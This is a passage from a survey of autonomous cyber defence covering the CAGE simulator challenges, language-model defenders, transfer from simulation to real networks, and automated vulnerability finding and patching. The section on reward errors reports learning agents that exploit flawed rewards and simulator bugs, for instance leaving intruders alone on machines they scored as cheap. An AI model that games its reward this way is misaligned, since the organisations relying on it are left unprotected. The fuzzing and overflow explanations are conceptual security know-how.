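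A playbook is a form of automation that responds to an alert with the actions its author wrote. Its great merit is that anyone can read in advance what it will do, but the right response often depends on facts outside the alert. Isolating a clerk's computer at three in the morning does little harm on most nights but a lot on the night of the payroll run. An author can add a condition for payroll night and another for the backup server, but somebody has to keep all the conditions up to date as the network changes. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, give this upkeep as the reason researchers turned to defenders that learn. A playbook also treats each alert separately, even though an intruder who has taken over one machine is usually moving towards another.

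### NATO's reference architecture

Between 2016 and 2019 a NATO research group, IST-152, drew up a general design for a defender that would make such judgements itself. The group had military equipment in mind. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expected agents to patrol friendly networks and react far faster than people, before hostile software could do major damage or destroy the agents. An armoured vehicle may have no radio link and no crew member who knows how to remove malicious software, so the agent on board would have to work alone. It would deal with intruders once they were inside, not keep them out.

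Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, describe the parts:

| Component | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Data from the defended system, its surroundings and the agent itself | Records for the other components |
| World state identification | Those records and stored knowledge | An estimate of what is happening, and of whether earlier plans are working |
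| Planning | That estimate | Several possible plans of countermeasures |
| Action selection | The plans | One plan, after ranking them by such things as cost, speed and risk |
| Action execution | The chosen plan | Orders to the defended system, and a list of effects for sensing to watch |
| Collaboration and negotiation | Messages from other agents, a command centre or a person | A shared conclusion or a joint plan |
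| Learning | The agent's accumulated data | Updated knowledge and adjustments to the agent |

The components share four stores of information. The first, the world model, describes the agent, the defended system and the threats, in both good and degraded condition. The second holds the current state and its history. The third, called world dynamics, holds rules about how things behave and what effects an action should have. The fourth holds the agent's goals, including the limits on what it may do.

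This is IBM's loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with some useful additions. Planning is separate from selection, so a designer could let software propose drastic plans while restricting which ones it may choose. The components can also send work back. If the planning component lacks the information to draw up a plan, it can request a better estimate of the situation, which may require more sensor data.

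Théron and Kott also describe how several agents might work together as a swarm. Each agent could be a complete defender or perform one function, such as sensing or planning. A master agent could direct simple clients, or the agents could organise themselves. Dividing the work keeps each agent small but makes them all depend on communication. Kott and colleagues warned that losing the connection would severely impair agents that rely on a swarm. On a battlefield, the agents' messages might also reveal them to the enemy.

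Théron and Kott called the architecture very preliminary and did not expect agents to be in daily military use for 10 to 15 years, that is, until between 2029 and 2034. The design specifies what each component must deliver but not how to build it. Somebody still has to fill in the world model and the rules of world dynamics, the same kind of work that had proved hard in CSISM.

### Defence as a partially observed decision problem

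Reinforcement learning can produce the planning and selection components without hand-written rules. Researchers first state the defender's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of repeated choices made with incomplete information. Le and Stadler did this for CAGE 2, a simulated office and factory network that many groups use as a test.

The *state*, S, is the full truth about the network at one moment. For every machine it records how far the attacker has got, which services are running and which of them the attacker has scanned. Even this small network has around 10³⁹ possible states. The defender never sees the state. It receives an *observation*, O, such as an alarm on one machine, which may be missing when there is an attack. It then chooses an *action*, D, and receives a *reward*, R, which in CAGE 2 is zero at best and otherwise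 negative. The defender's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return over an episode of T steps:

J = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T

The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Le and Stadler trained their defenders with γ = 0.99 but scored them with γ = 1, so every step counted equally in the score.

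Because the state is hidden, the best a defender can do is keep a *belief*, b(s), the probability of each state given everything it has seen and done. After action d and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′, d) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, d) × b(s)

The sum is the predicted probability of s′ before the observation arrived, and the first factor adjusts it for how likely that observation is in state s′. This is Bayes' rule again, applied at every step. A *policy* is a rule that turns beliefs into actions, and training is a search for a good policy.

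Nobody can compute the sum exactly over 10³⁹ states, so Le and Stadler keep a sample of guesses about the state instead. At each step they run the guesses forward in the simulator and keep those that produce the observation the defender received. They then pick one surviving guess at random and feed it to a neural network that selects the action. They trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in this field. PPO plays a batch of episodes, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, lowers that of the others, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. One training run took 400 updates of 100 episodes each, or 40,000 attacks in total, which is why nobody trains such an agent on a working network.

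### One step in the CybORG simulator

The attacks take place in CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator. Suppose an attacker in CAGE 2 has just broken into an enterprise server and the intrusion detector has raised an alarm. The alarm does not show how much control the attacker has. In Le and Stadler's model, an attacker who breaks into one of these servers through the web software gets an ordinary user's access, while one who uses the file-sharing service gets full control. The defender moves before the attacker in each step, and if the attacker has only user access, its next move will turn that into full control.

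*Restore* reinstalls the server and always evicts the attacker, but carries a 1-point penalty. *Remove* deletes the attacker's programs without a penalty, but works only against user access. *Analyse* investigates the server, also without a penalty. Each further step with the attacker on the server carries a 1-point penalty.

Let p be the defender's estimate of the probability that the attacker has only user access. Restoring the server now carries a penalty of 1. If the defender tries to remove the attacker and fails, the server stays compromised for another step and then needs restoring, for a total penalty of 2. The average penalty for removal is therefore 2(1 − p), so removal is better than restoring when p is above one half. For example, the average penalty for removal is 0.4 at p = 0.8 and 1.4 at p = 0.3. Analysing first is the worst choice here, because the attacker has full control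 by the time the result arrives and the penalty is 2 whatever the result.

This sum assumes that the defender knows immediately when a removal has failed. In Le and Stadler's model the defender generally gets the same observation whether the removal worked or not, which makes removal riskier than the sum suggests. A good policy also accounts for later losses, because some servers lead to the operational server that runs the factory, and every step in which the attacker interrupts that server loses the defender another 10 points. A trained agent learns which actions score well by trying the alternatives thousands of times, without doing any of this arithmetic explicitly.

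### The CAGE challenges

CybORG became the field's common testing ground through the CAGE challenges, public contests run under The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describe the second contest in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. Their group is part of the department for which Dowse had written.

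The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines in three subnets: user computers, enterprise servers, and the operational machines that keep the factory running. The defender chooses among 145 actions and faces one of three scripted attackers without being told which. "B-line" starts with the network layout and heads straight for the operational server. "Meander" explores and takes over each machine it finds before moving on. The third does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone. Kiely and colleagues ran each defender against each attacker for 1,000 episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with zero as a perfect score.

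| Challenge | What agents defended | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1 | 13 machines, with 54 defensive actions | Winner, 100 steps: −8.09 against B-line, −4.58 against Meander |
| CAGE 2 | The same layout, with 145 actions | Winner, 100 steps: −13.76 and −16.60. Le and Stadler in 2025: −12.82 and −11.56 |
| CAGE 3 | A shifting network of drones, with several defenders | Hand-written heuristics took the top places |
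| CAGE 4 | Four linked networks with simulated users and five defenders | Published scores over 500 steps: −193.68 (KEEP) and −129.53 (H-MARL Expert) |

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the winning team's account, reports the CAGE 1 scores, and *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports the outcome of CAGE 3. Scores from different challenges are not comparable because the challenges differ in penalties and length.

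The agents perform well under these rules. The defender loses 10 points for each step in which the operational server is interrupted. The CAGE 1 winner lost an average of 8 points over 100 steps, so it almost always kept the attacker away from that server. The choice of algorithm explains only part of the difference between good and bad defenders. Two CAGE 2 entries used plain PPO, but against B-line one lost about 17 points and the other about 30.

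The winners of the first two contests used a hierarchy. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the CAGE 1 team trained one expert against B-line and another against Meander, then trained a selector to choose between them. Cardiff University won CAGE 2 with a similar design. This design works well as long as the attacker is one of the two. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that when Meander was merely slowed down, the Cardiff agent mistook it for B-line, chose the wrong expert and did very badly, although a slower attacker should be easier to stop. Le and Stadler reported about 30% less loss than Cardiff against Meander, but this comparison also needs caution because they trained a separate policy for each attacker, while the Cardiff agent had to work out which one it faced.

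CAGE 4 is closer to a real organisation. Its five defenders each see only part of the network and can send one another a single byte per step. A restore takes five steps and a removal takes three. Simulated employees use the services and occasionally fall for phishing. Rice and colleagues reproduced the published scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders whose trained versions are public, and then altered the attacker. Their variant uses the same techniques as the standard attacker but takes full control sooner and keeps returning to machines it already holds. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843.

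Part of that increase was unavoidable, because the new attacker spends more time on actions that reduce the defender's score, but much of it could have been avoided. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that used the attacker's true location to order the restoration of every machine it held. This recovered 67% of the extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert. Much of the trained agents' shortfall came from not knowing where the attacker was, so better detection would have helped them as much as better decisions.

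Small differences between scores mean little. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same 100 episodes could differ by up to 14.9 points, while first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. Rice and colleagues also retrained KEEP from three random starting points with a repaired version of its training code, and the average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

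### When the reward is wrong

A learning agent maximises the reward as written, including any mistakes in it. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that an intruder has full control of an ordinary user's computer, and 1 point for restoring the computer. Restoring it improves the score only if the intruder would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps or used it to reach a server, so an agent that maximises its reward will leave such an intruder alone near the end of an episode. The designers regarded user computers as non-critical, which is defensible for a factory. But if an organisation kept payroll files on those computers, an agent trained with the same penalties would learn to tolerate the theft of those files.

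Programming errors can have the same effect. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator. Because of one bug, only certain types of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, so an agent trained on that version gained little reward by resisting the other types.

Rice and colleagues measured a subtler case in CAGE 4, where the simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine. The reward tables in the challenge's instructions omit this penalty, which makes up 41% of KEEP's total loss. The simulator also discards, without notice, any order given to an agent that is still busy with its previous action, but it still deducts the point if that order was a restore. Rice and colleagues added their restoring rule to H-MARL Expert without checking whether the agents were busy. Against the standard attacker, the rest of the score improved by 21.7 points.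 The restore penalties grew by 46.0 points, so the overall score fell by 24.3, and choosing between defenders by score would have meant rejecting the one that protected the network better.

Some penalty for restoring a machine is reasonable, because the machine is out of service while its software is reinstalled. But the designer has to set a penalty for every such disruption, for every kind of machine, before training starts. These penalties depend on the differences in importance that Dowse listed under variability, which real organisations have seldom written down. An agent trained with the wrong penalties will still achieve a high score, so the error shows only when someone examines what the agent did to the network.

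### Language models as defenders

A language-model agent already has general knowledge of security and needs no training on the network it defends. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents in CAGE 4 alongside trained ones. At each step, a program turned the simulator's data into a short text listing suspicious activity, the result of the last action and messages from other defenders. The model then output an action and a justification.

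The trained agents scored much better than the language-model agents. A team of five KEEP agents, which Castro and colleagues had trained themselves with an added message format, averaged −493 against several types of attacker. A team of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 and took about 104 times as long. Each test lasted only two episodes, but a fivefold gap is too large to be due to chance.

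The two teams also defended differently. The trained agent mostly watched, waited and removed malicious programs, and restored machines or blocked traffic only as a last resort. A language-model agent running on o3-mini set decoys and investigated, and avoided restoring machines altogether. Some of its errors were misreadings, such as attributing a message to the wrong colleague. Others came from the instructions. Castro and colleagues wanted realistic reasoning, so they did not tell the models about the reward, and they described restoring and blocking as disruptive. They also left out the option to wait while an action was in progress. The trained agents had learned all of this from experience.

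Against an attacker trying to disrupt a few services, the GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than no defence at all. Castro and colleagues think the reward misrepresented the network's security, because it penalises lost service and gives little weight to an attacker who quietly holds full control.

The result therefore applies to particular models under particular instructions. Castro and colleagues, who favoured small models to save time, also tried o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in mixed teams of one language-model agent and four trained ones. Of these and GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini scored best but was the slowest. All four are now far behind the leading models, so the gap of early 2025 is weak evidence of how a current model would do on CAGE 4.

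One way to combine the approaches is to have the language model advise the learning agent. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a model reviews the agent's recent failures in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 and recommends how to treat particular machines. The agent receives this advice through its reward. In CAGE 2, the model can recommend only analysing, removing or restoring, while the agent can use all 145 actions. Advice expires after a while so that it does not persist once the situation has changed. Because the agent still chooses the actions, it does not have to wait for a language model at every step.

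Stronger models have also defended networks of virtual machines, where they type commands instead of choosing from a simulator's menu. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, set language-model attackers against defenders running on Claude Opus 4.6 or on alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The defenders could harden machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. The result was the same for the 16 machines in a military exercise. In an exercise modelled on a company, Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

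On that company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that the larger model had left in place. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of machines it was defending, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results are much better than those Castro and colleagues obtained, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured success by counting captured targets and compromised machines, and did not include interrupted work. CAGE 4 penalises lost work, so running current models on it, with the penalties and the waiting rule explained to them, would give a fairer comparison with trained agents.

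## From simulated networks to real ones

The CAGE scores come from a program that calculates what each action would do to a network. A real network has delays, unreliable sensors and employees at work, and a defender that trained without them may do much worse there. Researchers call this loss the simulation-to-reality gap. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that CybORG's simulator left out network delays, while its more realistic counterpart did not represent networks at full scale. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch and colleagues, 2024) judged that earlier training environments were not realistic enough to produce agents for operational networks. Since then, researchers have tested simulator-trained agents on a network of 37 machines running real software, and have built agents that keep working when a network changes size. But they have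 published very few measurements of how much performance an agent loses when it moves out of the simulator.

### Simulation, emulation and live testing

A simulation represents machines and attacks as data, without running the software that real machines run. In an emulation, virtual machines run real operating systems and applications, while automated tools imitate attackers and employees. Live testing puts the defender on a network or equipment that is in use.

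| Method | What it costs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Computing time, plus the work of building the simulator | Whether an agent can learn the task as its designers described it |
| Emulation | Servers, upkeep, and as much time as the attacks take | Whether the agent copes with real sensors, delays and commands |
| Live testing | Interrupted work whenever the agent makes a mistake | Whether it copes with real users. Real attacks are too rare to test it thoroughly |

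Emulation is much slower than simulation. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) built an emulated network on which a 100-step attack takes about eight minutes. At that pace, the 40,000 attacks that Le and Stadler used to train one defender would take more than seven months. Most researchers therefore train agents in simulation, and some then test them in emulation.

Live tests are much rarer. In 2023 Lohn and colleagues found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) still wrote that technical limits kept agents from scaling beyond controlled environments, although their source was the 2024 paper by Oesch and colleagues. Du and Kiekintveld's test site was an emulation with no real users or attackers, though they call it an "operational network".

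The largest test of a transferred agent took place in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a facility for practising attack and defence. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and then had them defend 37 virtual machines in the range for two hours at a time. Every 30 seconds the software collected new alerts from Wazuh, an open-source monitoring tool. The agent could then switch off one machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. An automated attacker called Lore either explored the network or followed the fastest path to the payroll server. The 134 attacks took eleven days of running time, excluding the half hour the network needed to settle before each one.

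### What simulators leave out

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists and divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and the real one. The second arises when designers turn a network into inputs, actions and rewards for an agent, and a more realistic simulator does not remove it.

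Simulators often give agents better information than they would have on a real network. Some provide a list of compromised machines, which no sensor can supply. Hicks and colleagues call such inputs "magic" observations. The Swedish simulator likewise reported the attacker's steps directly to the agent. On the virtual machines, Nyberg and colleagues had to infer those steps from Wazuh's alerts, using a mapping they had written by hand. When they ran the network with simulated employees but no attacker, each type of attack step was still falsely reported in an average of 3.3% of the checks made every 30 seconds, or about eight times in two hours. Because of an error in the mapping, the agents never saw one type of step, an attempt to connect to another part of the network.

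Nyberg and colleagues also measured how much it helps to train with imperfect inputs. They trained one agent on error-free reports and another on reports with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks. On the virtual machines, with simulated employees present, the second agent's costs were 40% lower against the exploring attacker and 56% lower against the guided one. Real errors were more frequent than those in training, so even a rough imitation of them helped.

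Many simulators also leave out delays. They let the attacker and defender take turns and treat every step as equally long, whereas real actions take from seconds to minutes and overlap. In CAGE 2, an agent that trained with immediate alarms may learn to delete an intruder's programs, which works only until the intruder gains full control. If alarms on the real network arrive one step late, the deletion may fail.

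Commands usually succeed in simulation. Nyberg and colleagues assumed that theirs would, but Wazuh sometimes failed to carry out a command because its queues were full. The first version of the blocking command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so the agent could no longer see what the intruder was doing there. Agents can learn to tolerate some of these faults. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents in simulated ship systems developed winning strategies more than 95% of the time when they saw only 75% of the alerts. They could still learn successful defences when only half of their actions worked.

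Scripted attackers are a separate problem, because an agent may learn the script instead of learning to defend. Cardiff's winning agent in CAGE 2 lost to a slower version of a familiar attacker for this reason. Emulation does not solve the problem, because its attackers are usually scripts or automated tools too. In the Swedish test, the choice between the exploring and the guided attacker affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied. Hicks and colleagues recommend attackers that change strategy or learn alongside the defender.

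The last omission is ordinary users. Du and Kiekintveld give the example of an administrator's routine health check, which produces the same port scan as an intruder looking for a way in. An agent that has never encountered such activity will treat it as an attack. Against the guided attacker, adding simulated employees to the Swedish network raised the costs of every active automated defender by 80 to 109%, mainly because the defenders reacted to false alarms. In an early version, the employees could also turn machines on, and they kept restarting the ones that the defender had shut down. The researchers eventually removed this ability, although real employees have it.

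### Networks that change size

Suppose a network has three machines. For each machine, the agent receives two numbers, one for whether there is an alarm and one for whether the machine is on. It can isolate or restore any machine, or wait, so its neural network has six inputs and seven outputs. If the organisation adds two machines, the agent needs ten inputs and eleven outputs, which the old neural network doesn't have. A designer can include spare inputs and outputs from the start, but the agent will not have learned how to use them. The agent also relies on the order of the machines. If a printer takes the position that the payroll server used to hold, the agent will defend the printer as if it were the payroll server.

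Retraining solves the problem only until the next change, and office networks change constantly. Nyberg and colleagues found a handful of earlier studies that trained and tested reinforcement learning agents on virtual machines. All the agents assumed a fixed set of machines, and every network had fewer than ten.

A graph-based agent avoids the fixed list. It represents the network as a set of points with links between them, and it applies the same learned calculation at every point. In simplified form, each machine v starts with a set of numbers h(v) describing its type and any alarms, and the agent repeatedly updates them:

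new h(v) = f( h(v), sum of h(u) over all machines u linked to v )

After one round, h(v) reflects the machine's immediate neighbours, and after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours. A second learned function then scores each possible action on each machine, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Nyberg and colleagues used four rounds, and their graph also included accounts and network connections. If the network has five machines instead of three, the agent applies the same functions to each of the five. It identifies the payroll server by its links and attributes, regardless of its position in a list.

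The evidence for this remedy is good but narrow. Nyberg and colleagues found that removing machines from a set of three before some of the attacks had no significant effect on any defender's costs. They never added machines, which is the harder case. Miles and colleagues report that, in simulation, a graph-based defender did better on unfamiliar networks when it had trained on more networks. They used GPT-4 to generate 80 networks and kept 20 for testing.

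The same paper describes agents that combine their own beliefs about an attack with those of neighbouring agents. After training on one network of nine machines, these agents won 93.5% of the time on a different network of nine, almost as often as agents trained there (94.4%). On a network of 50 machines they won 88.4% of the time, but the researchers called this result only indicative.

The number of possible actions poses a similar difficulty. As Vyas and colleagues noted, a company may have thousands of machines, and on each one an agent could stop any process or quarantine any file. No agent could try all these actions in training. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, made the actions modular, so that the agent chooses a response from a short, fixed list and the system then uses intrusion alerts to choose the machine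 it applies to. As the network grows, the list stays the same length and the agent does not need retraining. However, the choice of machine depends on the quality of the alerts. Dudman and Bull tested the design in CAGE 4, which has realistic alerts but is still a simulation.

### Results on the Swedish network

To score the defenders, Nyberg and colleagues used ratings that an outside party had given each type of machine for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In each 30-second step, a compromised office computer cost 7 points, one that the defender had switched off cost 5, and one whose traffic it had blocked cost 2.5. The average totals with simulated employees present were as follows, with lower numbers being better:

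| Defender | Exploring attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained on error-free reports | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained on reports with errors | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Only the agent that trained with errors did better than the simple rule. Against the exploring attacker, it also did better than no defence, although its results varied widely from one attack to the next. Against the guided attacker, which compromised few valuable machines, having no defence led to smaller total losses than any of the automated defenders. The better agent prevented 1,228 points of damage from that attacker but caused 4,157 points of lost service.

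The scoring explains much of this. The agents could not reverse an action, so if they blocked one office computer by mistake at the start, they lost 600 points over two hours. Five such mistakes lost more points than leaving the guided attacker unopposed. A defender able to reconnect a machine after checking it would probably have done better. But the five people, who all had experience of log analysis, had the same two commands and kept their losses low by ignoring most false alarms. They used Wazuh's own display, which gave them more context than the agent's list of attack steps. Their averages are rough because only two or three people faced each attacker.

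Testing a defender that does nothing also exposed a fault that had left the attacker largely inactive for several rounds. The researchers had credited their defenders with stopping the attacker until they compared the results with those of the idle defender.

Nyberg and colleagues do not give the agents' costs in the simulator on the same scale, so their results show how well the transferred agents performed but not how much performance they lost in the transfer. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) had named the size of this loss as a key question for future work. One of the few available figures comes from an older source, the original report on CybORG. According to Du and Kiekintveld, it found that policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator.

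### The British and American programmes

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which ended in March 2025, planned a transfer test from the outset. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, funded the programme. Nearly all the published results come from the contractors or Dstl, so these organisations are describing their own work.

The contractor QinetiQ supplied several environments for the programme, including the two in the transfer test. PrimAITE is a simulator that QinetiQ later released as open-source software. PalisAIDE is more realistic. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), it grew from a simple prototype into a full virtual cyber range. Both represented a military communication network with two kinds of attacker and several kinds of user. Three other contractors trained agents in PrimAITE, and QinetiQ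 then tested the best agent in PalisAIDE.

QinetiQ judged the agents by mission success, meaning how far the network's users could still achieve four military and network objectives. It measured this with neither an attack nor a defender, with an attack alone, with both, and with the defender alone to see how much harm it did by itself. This is a better measure than a CAGE score, because an agent cannot do well by protecting machines that nobody needs. QinetiQ says that the move exposed gaps in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust. Its account gives no scores, and describes QinetiQ as the independent evaluator although the company had supplied the environments. According to Hicks and colleagues, a 2025 conference paper by James Short of QinetiQ reported some success in transferring agents but also a significant engineering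 challenge.

Other parts of the programme used physical equipment. Miles and colleagues describe an agent that defended a testbed of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops against a real attack. It blocked specific connections instead of disconnecting whole machines, and the researchers judged its responses comparable to those of a human defender. Their paper lists three example responses but no success rate. Frazer-Nash reports that the same type of agent was successfully integrated into a Dstl drone system in initial field trials. In *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), the company claims that a demonstration on a representative military industrial control system was a world first, but it gives no success rate.

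These trials show that a trained agent can operate real equipment, which Lohn and colleagues could only list as a requirement in 2023. They provide little evidence about large networks. In August 2024, the largest network that the programme's trained agents had been firmly shown to defend had about 20 machines. Trained agents also sometimes had only a small advantage over simpler methods. In an early PrimAITE test, the learning agent beat an expert's hand-written rules in only about half the cases, although it adapted to a configuration mistake that the rules had missed.

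DARPA's CASTLE programme (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments) ran from 2022 to 2025. As part of the programme, a team at Vanderbilt University built an emulation testbed and used CAGE 2 to compare agents in the testbed and in the CybORG simulator. The agents were behaviour trees, branching structures that control which task an agent performs next, with some learned components. The team used a separate check to look for situations unlike those in training. In a status report on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, the team says this check revealed differences between the simulator and the testbed. The team also says the agents are robust to adaptive attacks, but gives no figures for either claim.

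### Training on real software

Another approach is to bring training closer to the real network. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) presents an emulator that automatically generates a simulator. An agent can then train quickly in this simulator, which is based on how real software behaves instead of on a designer's assumptions.

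Du and Kiekintveld went further and trained a defender directly on eight virtual machines. Three days of training leave time for only about 500 attacks, so the agent must learn a lot from each one. It uses its records to build a model of how the network behaves, then practises on sequences of events that the model generates. The model separates changes caused by the defender from those caused by ordinary users, and estimates which type of attacker is present. The attacker's type matters when the agent considers using a decoy, because a cautious intruder will withdraw from one while a greedy intruder may carry on.

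With the same amount of computing, the agent lost about half as many points as two standard learning methods. This is strong evidence that training on real software is becoming practical. However, the test covered one small network and two scripted attackers. Training on a working company network would still mean letting the agent make its early mistakes there.

Designers can also narrow the gap by having the agent direct security tools that organisations already use. Frazer-Nash (2024) describes a training environment in which the defender acts through Elastic's security software and the attacker uses Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for imitating intruders. The agent therefore learns only actions that exist outside the simulator. The Swedish agents also worked through an existing tool, Wazuh, and the full queues and blocked alerts there show that such tools have their own faults. An agent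 should check whether each command worked, which is difficult when the command switched off the machine that would confirm it.

### Language models without retraining

A language-model agent can read a description of an unfamiliar network and start defending it, so it needs no retraining when machines are added. In the UK programme, a contractor tested GPT-4 without training it for the task. According to Frazer-Nash's newsletter, GPT-4 won 90% of the time in a simulated ship system and 100% of the time in PrimAITE. The newsletter doesn't give win rates for a defender that does nothing, so it is unclear how much GPT-4 contributed. GPT-4 maintained its performance when the environments changed slightly, but only where its existing knowledge still applied.

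These results contrast with the poor scores that Castro and colleagues obtained from small language models in CAGE 4, perhaps largely because the tasks differed in difficulty. Better evidence comes from the defenders that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran on virtual machines, because they did not have to transfer from a simulator. Language models remove the need to retrain for each network, but they still depend on the alerts they receive, and someone still has to tell them which machines matter and how much harm an interruption would do. In the Swedish test, the outside party that had rated the machines provided that information.

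## Finding and repairing software flaws automatically

Autonomy has advanced further in finding and repairing software flaws than in any other part of cyber defence, mainly because the software that looks for flaws can work on an exact copy of its target. It can crash, change and rerun the copy millions of times without interrupting anyone's work. It therefore largely avoids the problem faced by a defender trained in a simulator, which has to cope with a real network that behaves differently. In a 2025 contest, systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and repaired 43. AI models now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them.

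### How a cyber reasoning system works

A cyber reasoning system finds flaws in a program, proves that they are real and repairs them without human help. Suppose the program is an image viewer that sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a caption. Each image file contains a number giving the length of its caption, and the viewer copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. If the number is 300, the viewer writes 44 bytes into memory used for something else. This may crash the viewer or let an attacker take control of it.

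The system starts by generating inputs. In *fuzzing*, it randomly changes valid image files and runs the viewer on each one. If a changed file makes the viewer run code that no earlier file did, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. Fuzzing is fast, but it gets stuck at conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. If the viewer reads captions only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing.

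*Symbolic execution* analyses the paths through the code instead. It treats the bytes of the file as unknowns and collects the conditions for following a given path. In this example, the field must hold the right value and the stated length must be above 256. A solver then calculates a file that meets both conditions. The number of paths makes this difficult, since a program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion.

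Language models offer another way past such obstacles, because they can read the code and work out what format it expects. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used the systems' code and the organisers' records to analyse all seven systems in the 2025 final. Six of the teams used language models to produce starting files for their fuzzers, in each case by having the model write a short Python script that generates the file.

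To confirm the flaw, the system then builds the viewer with a *sanitiser*, a set of extra checks that halt the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not and report where this happened. If the same file halts the viewer again, the flaw is real, and the file serves as a proof of vulnerability.

A language model writes the patch. It receives the sanitiser's report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a change, such as rejecting captions longer than 256 bytes. The system rebuilds the viewer, runs it on the file that caused the crash and usually runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the model receives the error and tries again. All seven finalists used some version of this loop, and two of them also briefly fuzzed the repaired program.

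### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven cyber reasoning systems competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Each defended its own copies of a set of programs, attacked its rivals' copies, and lost points for patches that broke a program or slowed it down. The setting was much simpler than ordinary computing. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the later contest, describes it as a controlled testbed of simplified binaries (programs in machine code, without their source). The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the 2016 contest. It had seven system calls (requests such as reading input or allocating memory), compared with more than 300 in Linux.

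The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Days later Mayhem entered the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, which used the same kind of programs that year, and finished last of 15 teams. The best machine could not match the best human teams, even on a platform designed for machines. The result does not show that Mayhem was worse than an ordinary analyst, because the other 14 teams were human teams that had qualified for one of the hardest contests in the field.

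Fuzzing carried over to ordinary software, and every finalist in 2025 relied on it. Symbolic execution carried over less well. Zhang and colleagues found that only one finalist, Team Atlanta, used a form of it. The simplified setting had also left out much of the work that real projects involve, such as compiling a large program from source and producing files in complicated formats. Wireshark, a network analysis tool used in the 2025 final, has 4.9 million lines of code.

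### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software written in C and Java. For the scored part of the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws, most modelled on past ones, in versions of 24 projects. Each of the seven teams could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Some tasks covered a project's whole code and others only a recent change to it. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, with deductions for late or inaccurate work.

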